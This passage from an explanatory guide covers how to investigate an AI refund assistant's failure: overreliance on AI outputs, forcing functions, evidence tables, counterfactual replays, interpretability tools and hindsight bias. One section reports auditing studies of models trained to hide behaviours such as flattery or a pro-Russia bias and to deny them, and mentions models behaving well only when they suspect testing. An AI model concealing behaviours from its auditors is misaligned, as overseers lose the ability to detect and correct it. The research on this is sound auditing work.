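The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on cases where the AI was wrong. On the harder task, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

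Forcing steps did not improve accuracy over all the questions, so the gains on the AI's mistakes must have come with losses elsewhere. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which makes it possible to estimate how often people were right when the AI was right:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72% with plain explanations

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% with forcing steps

Dividing each figure by the matching overreliance rate gives the likelihood ratio for a person's agreement with the AI. With a forcing step, the ratio rises from about 1.1 (0.72 ÷ 0.64) to about 1.4 (0.67 ÷ 0.48). This rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that the step makes a reader's approval only slightly more informative. Agreement would raise a 50% belief that the AI is right to 58% instead of 53%.

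The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study gives no reason to prefer one. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task harder, and their average trust and preference were not significantly lower. The study is often summed up as showing that people disliked the designs that worked best, which is only partly right. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

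Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised correct full answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, high scorers improved by 21 points and low scorers by 17. They did not report a direct test of whether the gains differed, so it is plausible but not firmly established that high scorers benefited more. High scorers were also the group that trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations.

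### Later tests of forcing steps

A forcing step does not always help, and the results are much less clear for longer AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review writing by GPT-4o together with its step-by-step plan for the task. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first rating, people answered a question about an assumption behind the plan, one about what would happen if its most important step failed, both, or neither.

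People asked the "what if" question missed the errors most often, and people asked the assumptions question missed them least often. This was the only significant difference in overreliance, and neither group differed significantly from people asked no question. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. However, in its adjusted analysis, people asked that question had about half the odds of accurate feedback of people asked none (odds ratio 0.45), while in the raw percentages they were the most accurate group. The paper does not resolve this contradiction.

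Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance. An organisation that asks its investigators which step they found useful may therefore keep one that does not reduce overreliance.

Several people in the accompanying interviews treated the "what if" question as a reminder to double-check the plan and did not really imagine a different course of events. People given a general prompt to think of alternatives can evidently end up rechecking the same idea, so a review should name the alternatives to consider.

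*AI Watchdog* (2026), in a short survey of this research, concludes that forcing functions reduce uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions. It found no test of them against manipulative behaviour in a long conversation with an AI. An investigator who questions an activation oracle is also in a conversation, so she may need to stop and record a judgment several times. The survey also cites a study in which people judged more accurately when the AI's assessment was phrased as a question than as a causal explanation. A case manager could apply this by adding a question to a feature page, such as "Is this feature also active when the assistant refuses?"

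### The cost of checking

Forcing steps add effort, but making answers easier to check can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. They think explanations often fail because reading one takes about as much work as doing the task, and they give Bansal and colleagues' written justifications as an example.

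Five studies with a total of 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave an explanation, it usually drew its path on the maze, and a wrong path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the drawn path did not reduce overreliance. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it did.
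- Written directions ("left, up, right…") led to more overreliance than the drawn path, and did no better than showing no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
- They also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read or that came with harder mazes.

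A simple version of the argument is that someone will check an output when

probability that it is wrong × what accepting a wrong output would cost her > what checking costs her

Suppose the team lead thinks a feature label has a 10% chance of being misleading, and that she would spend five hours on rework if a finding were wrong. Even a check that always catches the error is worth only half an hour of her time. But if the retailer would lose the equivalent of 100 hours to forbidden refunds and a second review, the same check is worth ten hours to the retailer. A manager who wants the check done has to give her time for it and make it part of her job.

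The maze result applies only partly to interpretability outputs. Anyone can see when a line crosses a maze wall, but a feature page has no such visible sign that its label is wrong. The team can still make some checks quick. If the case manager marks the name and date of the policy document in each retrieval log, comparing the log with the feature list takes seconds. This comparison shows whether a suspected cause fits the records, but not whether the label describes the feature.

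### Considering the opposite

An investigator can read slowly and still consider only one cause. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy in 1984. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. People usually find the study that supports their view more convincing, and become more sure of that view.

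Telling one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. Another group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way had it produced the opposite result, and their bias largely disappeared. In a second experiment, on how people choose questions to test an impression of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

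In the refund case, the investigator would ask herself, "If this feature had pointed to the policy documents, would I have found the method just as convincing?" This takes a minute and works even for someone who thinks she is being objective. The students were judging studies on a moral issue, though, and an investigator may have no strong feelings about a feature list. She can also answer yes without thinking it through.

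A rival explanation needn't be the exact opposite of the favored one. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a second outcome reduced people's overconfidence in the first, if they found the second plausible. A rival explanation that nobody on the team finds plausible is therefore unlikely to help.

Asking for many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently were more likely to see the real outcome as inevitable than people who had to list two. They attribute this to the difficulty of listing ten, which people take as a sign that there were few real alternatives. The experiment concerned judgments about past events, but the same could easily happen with causes. A team lead who struggles to think of a tenth rival explanation may decide that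 her own theory must be right. Two or three serious rivals are probably enough to start with, and colleagues can add others based on the evidence.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more formal method. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described analysis of competing hypotheses in a 1999 book. Its main steps are:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the case differently.
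2. List the evidence, including anything that should have turned up but did not.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
4. Work across each row, judging how well that item fits every hypothesis, and set aside items that fit them all equally well.
5. Favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The one with the most evidence for it may only be the one that people looked hardest to support.
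6. Check how far the conclusion depends on one or two items.

Working across the rows is the important part, because someone who works down the column for her own theory can tick nearly every box without noticing that the other columns would have the same ticks.

Trials of the method have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of intelligence analysis, but not in those with experience. In a 2019 paper, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel compared intelligence analysts who used the method with others who did not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

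Filling in the table lets a colleague see which rival explanations the investigator considered and how she rated each item, and dispute a particular rating. It does not by itself improve anyone's conclusion.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Most tools give an answer and then a reason for it. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the user names the hypotheses she is considering and the tool provides evidence for and against each one, without making a recommendation. Miller argues that forcing functions only partly solve the problem because people still start from the machine's recommendation and either accept or reject it.

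Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. People using it made more accurate decisions and overrelied less than people who received a recommendation, though they also rejected good advice slightly more often. The result is encouraging but early, and it comes from the people who developed the idea. They did not test it on incident reviews.

For the refund team, such a tool would list the evidence for and against the outdated document being the cause, then do the same for the other two causes. The team lead may still ask only about her own theory. If a language model writes the evidence, it may also produce a persuasive case for any hypothesis she enters, just as an oracle may answer yes to a leading question. The team could check how readily the tool does this by asking about a cause they know is false.

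### Comparing the options

The times below are estimates, except for the 30-second wait.

| Option | Extra time | Evidence | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the output | Several minutes per output | Less overreliance than plain explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' study | A first reading so vague that it fits anything |
| Wait before seeing it | 30 seconds per output | Same study, no clear difference | Reading email |
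| See it only on request | One click | Same study, no clear difference | Clicking at once |
| Put the records beside the output | An hour or two to prepare | Good in mazes, untested with interpretability outputs | Ignoring the records |
| Consider the opposite | A minute per output | Student experiments on other subjects | Answering "yes" without thinking |
| Table of competing hypotheses | An hour or more per incident | Mixed trials | Token rivals, or ratings that suit the favourite |
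| Tool that gives evidence for and against | Minutes, once someone has built it | One favourable early test | Asking only about the favourite |

Deciding first has a practical advantage over waiting because it leaves a written judgment that a colleague can compare with the final one. Combining it with the records and the table might take a team half a day, which seems reasonable for an incident with 40 bad refunds but excessive for one with a single bad refund.

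Teams are most likely to undermine the table by entering token rivals. A team lead who must enter three causes can write her own theory, "user error" and "random glitch", and the form will look complete. The case manager should send back any rival that fails one of three tests. At least one person on the team should give it at least a 5% chance. It should be specific enough to predict something, such as which document the assistant opened. The person who finds it most likely should describe it, so the colleague who maintains the policy documents would write the entry for the outdated document. No trial has tested these rules, although Hirt and Markman's result supports insisting on plausible rivals.

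### The evidence table for the refund incident

The team's three causes all pass these tests. Each number in the table is the probability of finding the evidence in its row if the cause in its column is the real one. All the numbers are invented, and those for the log and the missing gap match the ones used earlier.

| Evidence | Gives way to upset customers | Outdated document | Changed system prompt | What it decides |
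|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the customers were angry | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Nothing |
| "Calming an upset person" active in 36 of the 40 approvals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nothing |
| "Dates and deadlines" active | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Nothing |
| Written explanation mentions wanting to settle the complaint | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Nothing |
| Calming feature about as active in 40 proper refusals | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Counts against upset customers |
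| Log shows the outdated document opened in all 40 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Favours the document |
| Someone edited the system prompt a week before the first bad refund | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Favours the prompt |

The first four items fit all three causes, so they don't help distinguish between the causes. Angry customers ask for refunds whatever is wrong with the assistant, and every refund conversation involves a purchase date. Three of the four items are interpretability outputs. A team lead who reads only her own column would see all four as separate confirmations.

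To combine the last three items, multiply each cause's prior probability by the numbers in its column:

- upset customers: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002
- outdated document: 0.3 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.054
- changed prompt: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.016

Dividing each result by their total, 0.072, gives about 3%, 75% and 22%. Including the first four rows would multiply all three results by the same amount and leave the percentages unchanged. The calculation assumes that one of the three causes is right and that the items are independent once the cause is known. Because of the second assumption, the table leaves out customers' reports that the assistant promised a 60-day return period. An assistant that had opened the old policy would naturally repeat it, so including those reports would count the log twice.

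Counting the evidence against each cause would be less useful. If any number of 0.2 or lower counts as evidence against a cause, there are three items against upset customers and one each against the document and the prompt. The count rules out the team lead's theory but leaves the other two causes tied, because it treats mild and strong surprises alike.

Heuer's last step is to check what the conclusion depends on. Here it depends on the table's assumption that a changed prompt would rarely lead the assistant to the outdated document. But the edit might have told the assistant to search the policy archive, where the old document is stored. If the probability in that cell were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the changed prompt's probability of being the cause would rise to 59% and the document's would fall to 39%. The two causes would then also be parts of one failure, because the edit would have sent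 the assistant to the old policy. The team can read the edited prompt to see whether it mentions the archive, but it would have to run the assistant with the old prompt restored to learn whether the edit changed which document the assistant opens.

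## Testing the suspected cause and weighing the evidence

Based on the evidence table, the refund team is about 75% sure that the outdated document is to blame, and puts the edited system prompt at 22%. More reading won't help much, so they have to run the assistant again with something changed to settle the matter.

The interpretability outputs can't show that the customers' distress caused the approvals. The calming feature may be responding to the customer's message, or to the apology the assistant is about to write, without affecting the refund. To test the cause, investigators have to remove the distress and see whether the approvals stop.

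### Changing one thing and running it again

In a counterfactual experiment, investigators change one thing in the input or the model, run the system many times, and compare:

effect = rate of the behaviour before the change − rate after the change

Investigators need many runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random. An assistant that approves a forbidden refund 85% of the time will refuse it on about one rerun in seven, even when nothing has changed.

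*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such experiments with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and investigates it by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses for each edit. A separate model answers the same yes/no question about every response, so the rates are comparable. An investigation costs about $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

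In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it misstated the range in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names caused the mistake.

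CHIVE also generates an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think many of these explanations are partly wrong, and they treat only the measured rates as true.

### Three tools that did not help

They then used the measured rates to test interpretability tools. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating model had chosen to test them.

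A language model, called the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some predictors could also query, up to five times, a tool that reads activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle. The scores below, from 1,294 claims about Gemma, give the probability that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

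| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, and neither more queries nor better instructions changed it.

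The predictors did pay attention to the tools, and the tools sometimes helped. In one case where a tool misled the predictor, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", having copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's text at that point was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor thought Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder's text, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer. The text was on topic and sounded sensible, much like "calming an upset person".

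The outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the cause for only three, or 0.6%. Counted by individual output, the share was 0.02%. Readers therefore have to infer the cause themselves, and a team lead with a theory will already have one in mind.

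### What the CHIVE test leaves open

The readers were AI agents, so the test doesn't show how human investigators would have done. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the agents read-only access, because altering the prompt or the model's activations would have amounted to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. An investigator with full access can use a tool to decide what to alter, which the test didn't measure.

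The behaviours were also fairly simple, and something in the prompt drove each of them. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, one of its authors says the result counts against the tools but does not test the strongest case for them, which is studying behaviour that is hard to understand from inputs and outputs alone. An example is a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

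This limit matters a lot to someone investigating deception but less to the refund team, whose three candidate causes are all things the assistant read.

### Gains on models with planted behaviours

The same kinds of tools have done better on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it, with sparse autoencoders among their methods. Three teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later showed that AI agents found the root cause of the same model's behaviour more often when they had a natural-language autoencoder. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

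Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the behaviour was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With three of these, in which another model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator, success rates were between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internals, helped on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker concealment training. On that group, success averaged 46.9% across five white-box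 tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger concealment training, the white-box tools lowered success by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

Average results can obscure cases where a tool helped. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when a sparse autoencoder was added. With either of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15. Another white-box method, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models falsely reported having faults and the investigator spent time on those faults.

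To explain why tools work on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves an obvious trace. If a model is hiding a secret word, the word shows up in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator only has to look for what doesn't belong. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stood out.

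Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, including a fondness for Italian food. They tried to make every version show its quirk about equally often, but how well four interpretability methods detected the quirks still varied widely with the training method. Models that acquired their quirk during a normal stage of training, which is more realistic, were often harder to interpret than models given the quirk afterwards.

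So a tool's record on planted behaviours is a poor guide to how well it will work on the refund assistant. The planted cases would be a closer match if the suspected cause were a supplier's recent retraining of the model.

### How much weight an output deserves

Karvonen and colleagues' data allow a rough likelihood ratio. A judge that didn't know which claims were true looked for anything in the natural-language autoencoder's outputs that supported them. It found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which gives

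0.47 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.6

Finding a clue should therefore raise a 50% belief to about 61%. Someone who has read the transcript should raise it by less, because most of the clues repeated information already there. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001. For a careful reader of the transcript, the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Activation oracles have a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Its answer may then contain only what an investigator could have learned by reading the conversation.

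Investigators should therefore separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool shows, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend for published case studies. Specific details that appear only in the tool's output are worth testing, but output that only agrees with the transcript shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

Outputs may still be a source of ideas, but a description of the behaviour can be enough to guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues took the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their tool to explain a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The true cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case, including the case of English prompts answered in Russian. The descriptions may have made guessing easier, because whoever wrote them knew the answers. Still,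 asking a colleague or a language model for five possible causes takes little time, and a team should do it before crediting a tool with an insight.

### Replaying the refund conversations

The refund team sets up a copy of the assistant with the model version, system prompt and document store it had during the incident, disconnected from the payment system. They start each replay before the assistant opened the policy, because an earlier reply promising a 60-day return period would carry the old rules into the new run. A colleague who doesn't know which version produced each reply judges only whether the assistant approved a refund that the policy forbids.

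They replay all 40 conversations unchanged, then again with each of three changes. The counts are invented. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for the drop.

| Version | Forbidden refunds, out of 40 | Fall, in percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 34 | – | – |
| Current policy document | 3 | 77.5 | 64 to 91 |
| Neutral customer wording | 31 | 7.5 | −10 to 25 |
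| Old system prompt | 33 | 2.5 | −14 to 19 |

The test needs the unchanged replay as a baseline. The team chose the 40 original conversations because they all ended in a forbidden refund, and some ended without one on a second attempt by chance. Compared with the original 40 instead of the replay, neutral wording would seem to have prevented nine refunds rather than three.

The document is clearly the main cause. Suppose the team had thought that replacing it had a 90% chance of cutting refunds by at least 50 points if it was to blame, and a 2% chance if it wasn't. A drop that large then has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises their belief from 75% to over 99%. Under Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds, the claim about the document counts as true and the other two count as false.

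The replay also rules out the combined failure that worried the team, in which the edited prompt sent the assistant to the old policy. The logs show that the assistant still opened the outdated document with the old prompt restored. With the current document in place, only three forbidden refunds remained, even though the customers were as angry as before and the edited prompt was still there, so neither the anger nor the edited prompt was enough to produce the other refunds without the outdated document.

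Nobody has explained the three remaining refunds. Distress may have made a smaller contribution, since the interval for neutral wording extends to 25 points. Running every conversation ten times would narrow that interval to about 2 to 13 points if the rates stayed the same.

The team should make two further checks:

- Someone should compare the rewritten customer messages with the originals. If the rewriting also removed a purchase date, the change tested two things at once. Karvonen and colleagues dropped about a tenth of their claims for this sort of reason.
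- The team should replay some permitted requests with the current document. An assistant that refused everybody would also have cut the forbidden refunds.

None of this tests the calming feature itself. That would require suppressing the feature inside the model, and the result would still need careful interpretation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that altering a feature can show that it affects the behaviour without showing that it is a natural unit of the model's computation. This hardly matters for the refund report, because the team needed to know why the assistant approved the refunds, and it now does.

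### Wording the finding

Lin and Liu read the abstracts of 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. An incident report can do most of this in a few sentences.

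It also helps to fix the wording for each strength of evidence in advance. These examples describe the refund incident as it would look with different amounts of evidence:

| Strength | What the team has | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by experiment | A replay that changed one thing, and an unchanged replay to compare it with | "Replacing the outdated policy document with the current one cut forbidden refunds from 34 to 3 in 40 replayed conversations. The outdated document caused most of them." |
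| Consistent with | Logs or transcripts that fit the cause, but no experiment | "The assistant opened the outdated document in all 40 conversations. This is consistent with the document having caused the refunds. We have not tested it." |
| Suggested only by an output | An interpretability output and nothing else | "A tool showed a feature labelled 'calming an upset person' in 36 of the 40 approvals. This suggests that customers' distress may have played a part. We have no other evidence for it." |

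Investigators should use "caused" or "because" only for findings at the top level. Phrases such as "the assistant was trying to placate the customer" also need care, since they sound descriptive but imply that a calmer customer would have got a different answer. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about statements that a model "viewed" its behaviour as legitimate.

The report should state the assumptions behind the experimental finding: "This assumes that the copy matched the assistant in use at the time, and that customers would have sent the same messages. If the supplier has since changed the model, the result applies only to the newer version." It should also include the numbers for the theory that failed: "Neutral wording reduced forbidden refunds from 34 to 31, a difference that could be due to chance."

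### When no replay is possible

Sometimes investigators can't rerun the incident because the supplier has withdrawn the model version, the logs are incomplete, or the behaviour is too dangerous to repeat. They may also be asking what the model "knew", which they can't test cleanly by editing the prompt.

Without an experiment, the strongest claim a team can make is usually that the outputs are "consistent with" the suspected cause, however many outputs agree. Comparing records from before and after a change can sometimes provide stronger evidence. If forbidden refunds began the day the old document was added to the document store, that timing is better evidence than any feature label, though something else may have changed that day. A replay on a newer version of the model is also worth running, provided the report says that it used a newer version.

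Investigators should state in the finding what evidence is missing, which other explanations remain possible, and what would resolve the question. For the refund team, the finding might read: "We could not replay these conversations because the supplier has withdrawn this version of the model. The logs are consistent with the outdated document having caused the refunds, but we cannot rule out the change to the system prompt. Replaying the conversations on the original version of the model, with the current document, would distinguish the two explanations."

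## Judging what could have been foreseen

The refund team can now say what caused the failure, but the retailer's managers will also want to know whether somebody should have foreseen it. Reports often answer both questions in one sentence, such as "The team failed to notice that the assistant was using an outdated policy." That sentence names a cause and blames the team, but the replay tested only the cause.

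Reviewers can explain an incident's cause using anything they have learned, including interpretability outputs they produced afterward. When judging whether someone should have foreseen the incident, they can use only what people knew at the time or could easily have found out. Two biases make this hard for reviewers who already know the outcome.

Hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable an event was. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Suppose that when the retailer changed its returns policy, a colleague added the new document to the assistant's files and left the old one there. A sensible person at the time might have put the chance of trouble at 10%. Hindsight bias would lead a manager to think anyone could have seen that trouble was likely. A manager with outcome bias may accept the 10% but still call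 the colleague careless, even though the manager would not have objected if the assistant had never opened the old document.

### Knowing how the war ended

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some groups, the passage ended with a sentence that gave the outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so most read a false one.

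| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the students gave a higher probability to the outcome they had heard about, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He calculated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled its odds. If the same held for the old document, a 10% risk would look like 18% to the managers.

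Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One line in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who didn't know the outcome rated the line's relevance at 4.28 out of 7, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78.

In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome. Students who had heard an outcome still put its probability 8.7 points higher than students who had not. This gap was not significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points. A reviewer has the same task as these students when she asks what the refund team should have expected.

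### The size of the effect

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The effect is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the spread of answers within a group. At 0.39, a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) called the effect small in *The hindsight bias*, an earlier analysis of 122 studies. Their correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 on the same scale, so the two analyses roughly agree.

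The effect may be smaller than that in an incident review, because an incident is a real event with a bad outcome. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions (general knowledge with factual answers) than in studies of real events or case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias have given mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, a 2021 study of 890 people succeeded with an effect of 0.60, but two later attempts failed. Two meta-analyses support the bias, so it is probably real, but a reviewer shouldn't assume it explains every harsh judgment.

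### Identical decisions, different results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether an outcome affects how people judge a decision even when it can't change their view of the odds. They described a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

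They got the same result with gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker had extra information. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In another experiment, students answered a questionnaire about an imagined fellow student who bet on drawing a red card and shared the winnings with them. In one version, the student first chose a deck with unknown proportions of red and black cards, then an ordinary deck. Of the 58 people who received this version, half read that both bets won and half that both lost. Drawing a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, so switching decks made more sense after a loss than after a win. Yet when the student won both times, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing.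 When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The original surgery experiment was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found the bias.

Professionals also judge by outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

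This is the study closest to an incident review, but some of the shift may not be bias. A written case leaves things out, so an anaesthetist might reasonably take a permanent injury as a hint of a mistake the summary didn't mention. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility by telling people they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Still, 30 points is a lot for such hints to explain. People reviewing the refunds should expect their verdict on the colleague who left the old document in place to depend partly on whether the mistake led to one forbidden refund or 40.

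### How a complete story makes people look careless

Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry have long complained about judgments made in hindsight. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, compares the course of an accident to a tunnel. The people inside could see only what was around them, while the investigator stands outside and sees where every branch led. He warns against saying what people "could have" or "should have" done, because that describes what they did not do and leaves out why their actual choice made sense to them.

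Dekker also warns against picking out the few facts that turned out to matter and asking why nobody noticed them, since people did not encounter those facts together. In the refund case, a policy change, a ticket and a slightly too generous refund may have been days apart, and different people may have handled them, even though a report's timeline lists them on consecutive lines.

Richard Cook, a physician, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, argue that such systems always contain dormant faults and that the people who run them constantly choose between conflicting goals. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues as saying that reviewers who know the outcome simplify the problem people faced and miss its uncertainties and competing demands. Fischhoff compares such a reviewer to someone who solves a maze backwards from the exit and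 may never notice where a person starting at the entrance could get lost.

Most of this literature is argument and case analysis, and its experimental support comes largely from studies like the ones above. Its reasoning can also excuse too much, because nearly every choice, including some very careless ones, made some sense to the person who made it. Reviewers therefore need a standard beyond the individual's own view, usually what a reasonably careful team would have done with the same information, time and staff.

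### What an interpretability output adds

An interpretability output can make a causal story look even more complete. Once the team knows about the outdated document, the feature labelled "dates and deadlines" looks like a warning that was there all along. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence failures before Pearl Harbor, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", while beforehand it is obscure and could mean several things.

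In the refund case, the feature was no use as a warning because it was active in nearly every refund conversation. Nobody knew to look at it, either. One person spending ten minutes per feature would need more than 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work, to read all 73,728 features of a sparse autoencoder like those Korznikov and colleagues trained. The team also ran the tool only after the refunds came to light, so there was no output to read before the incident.

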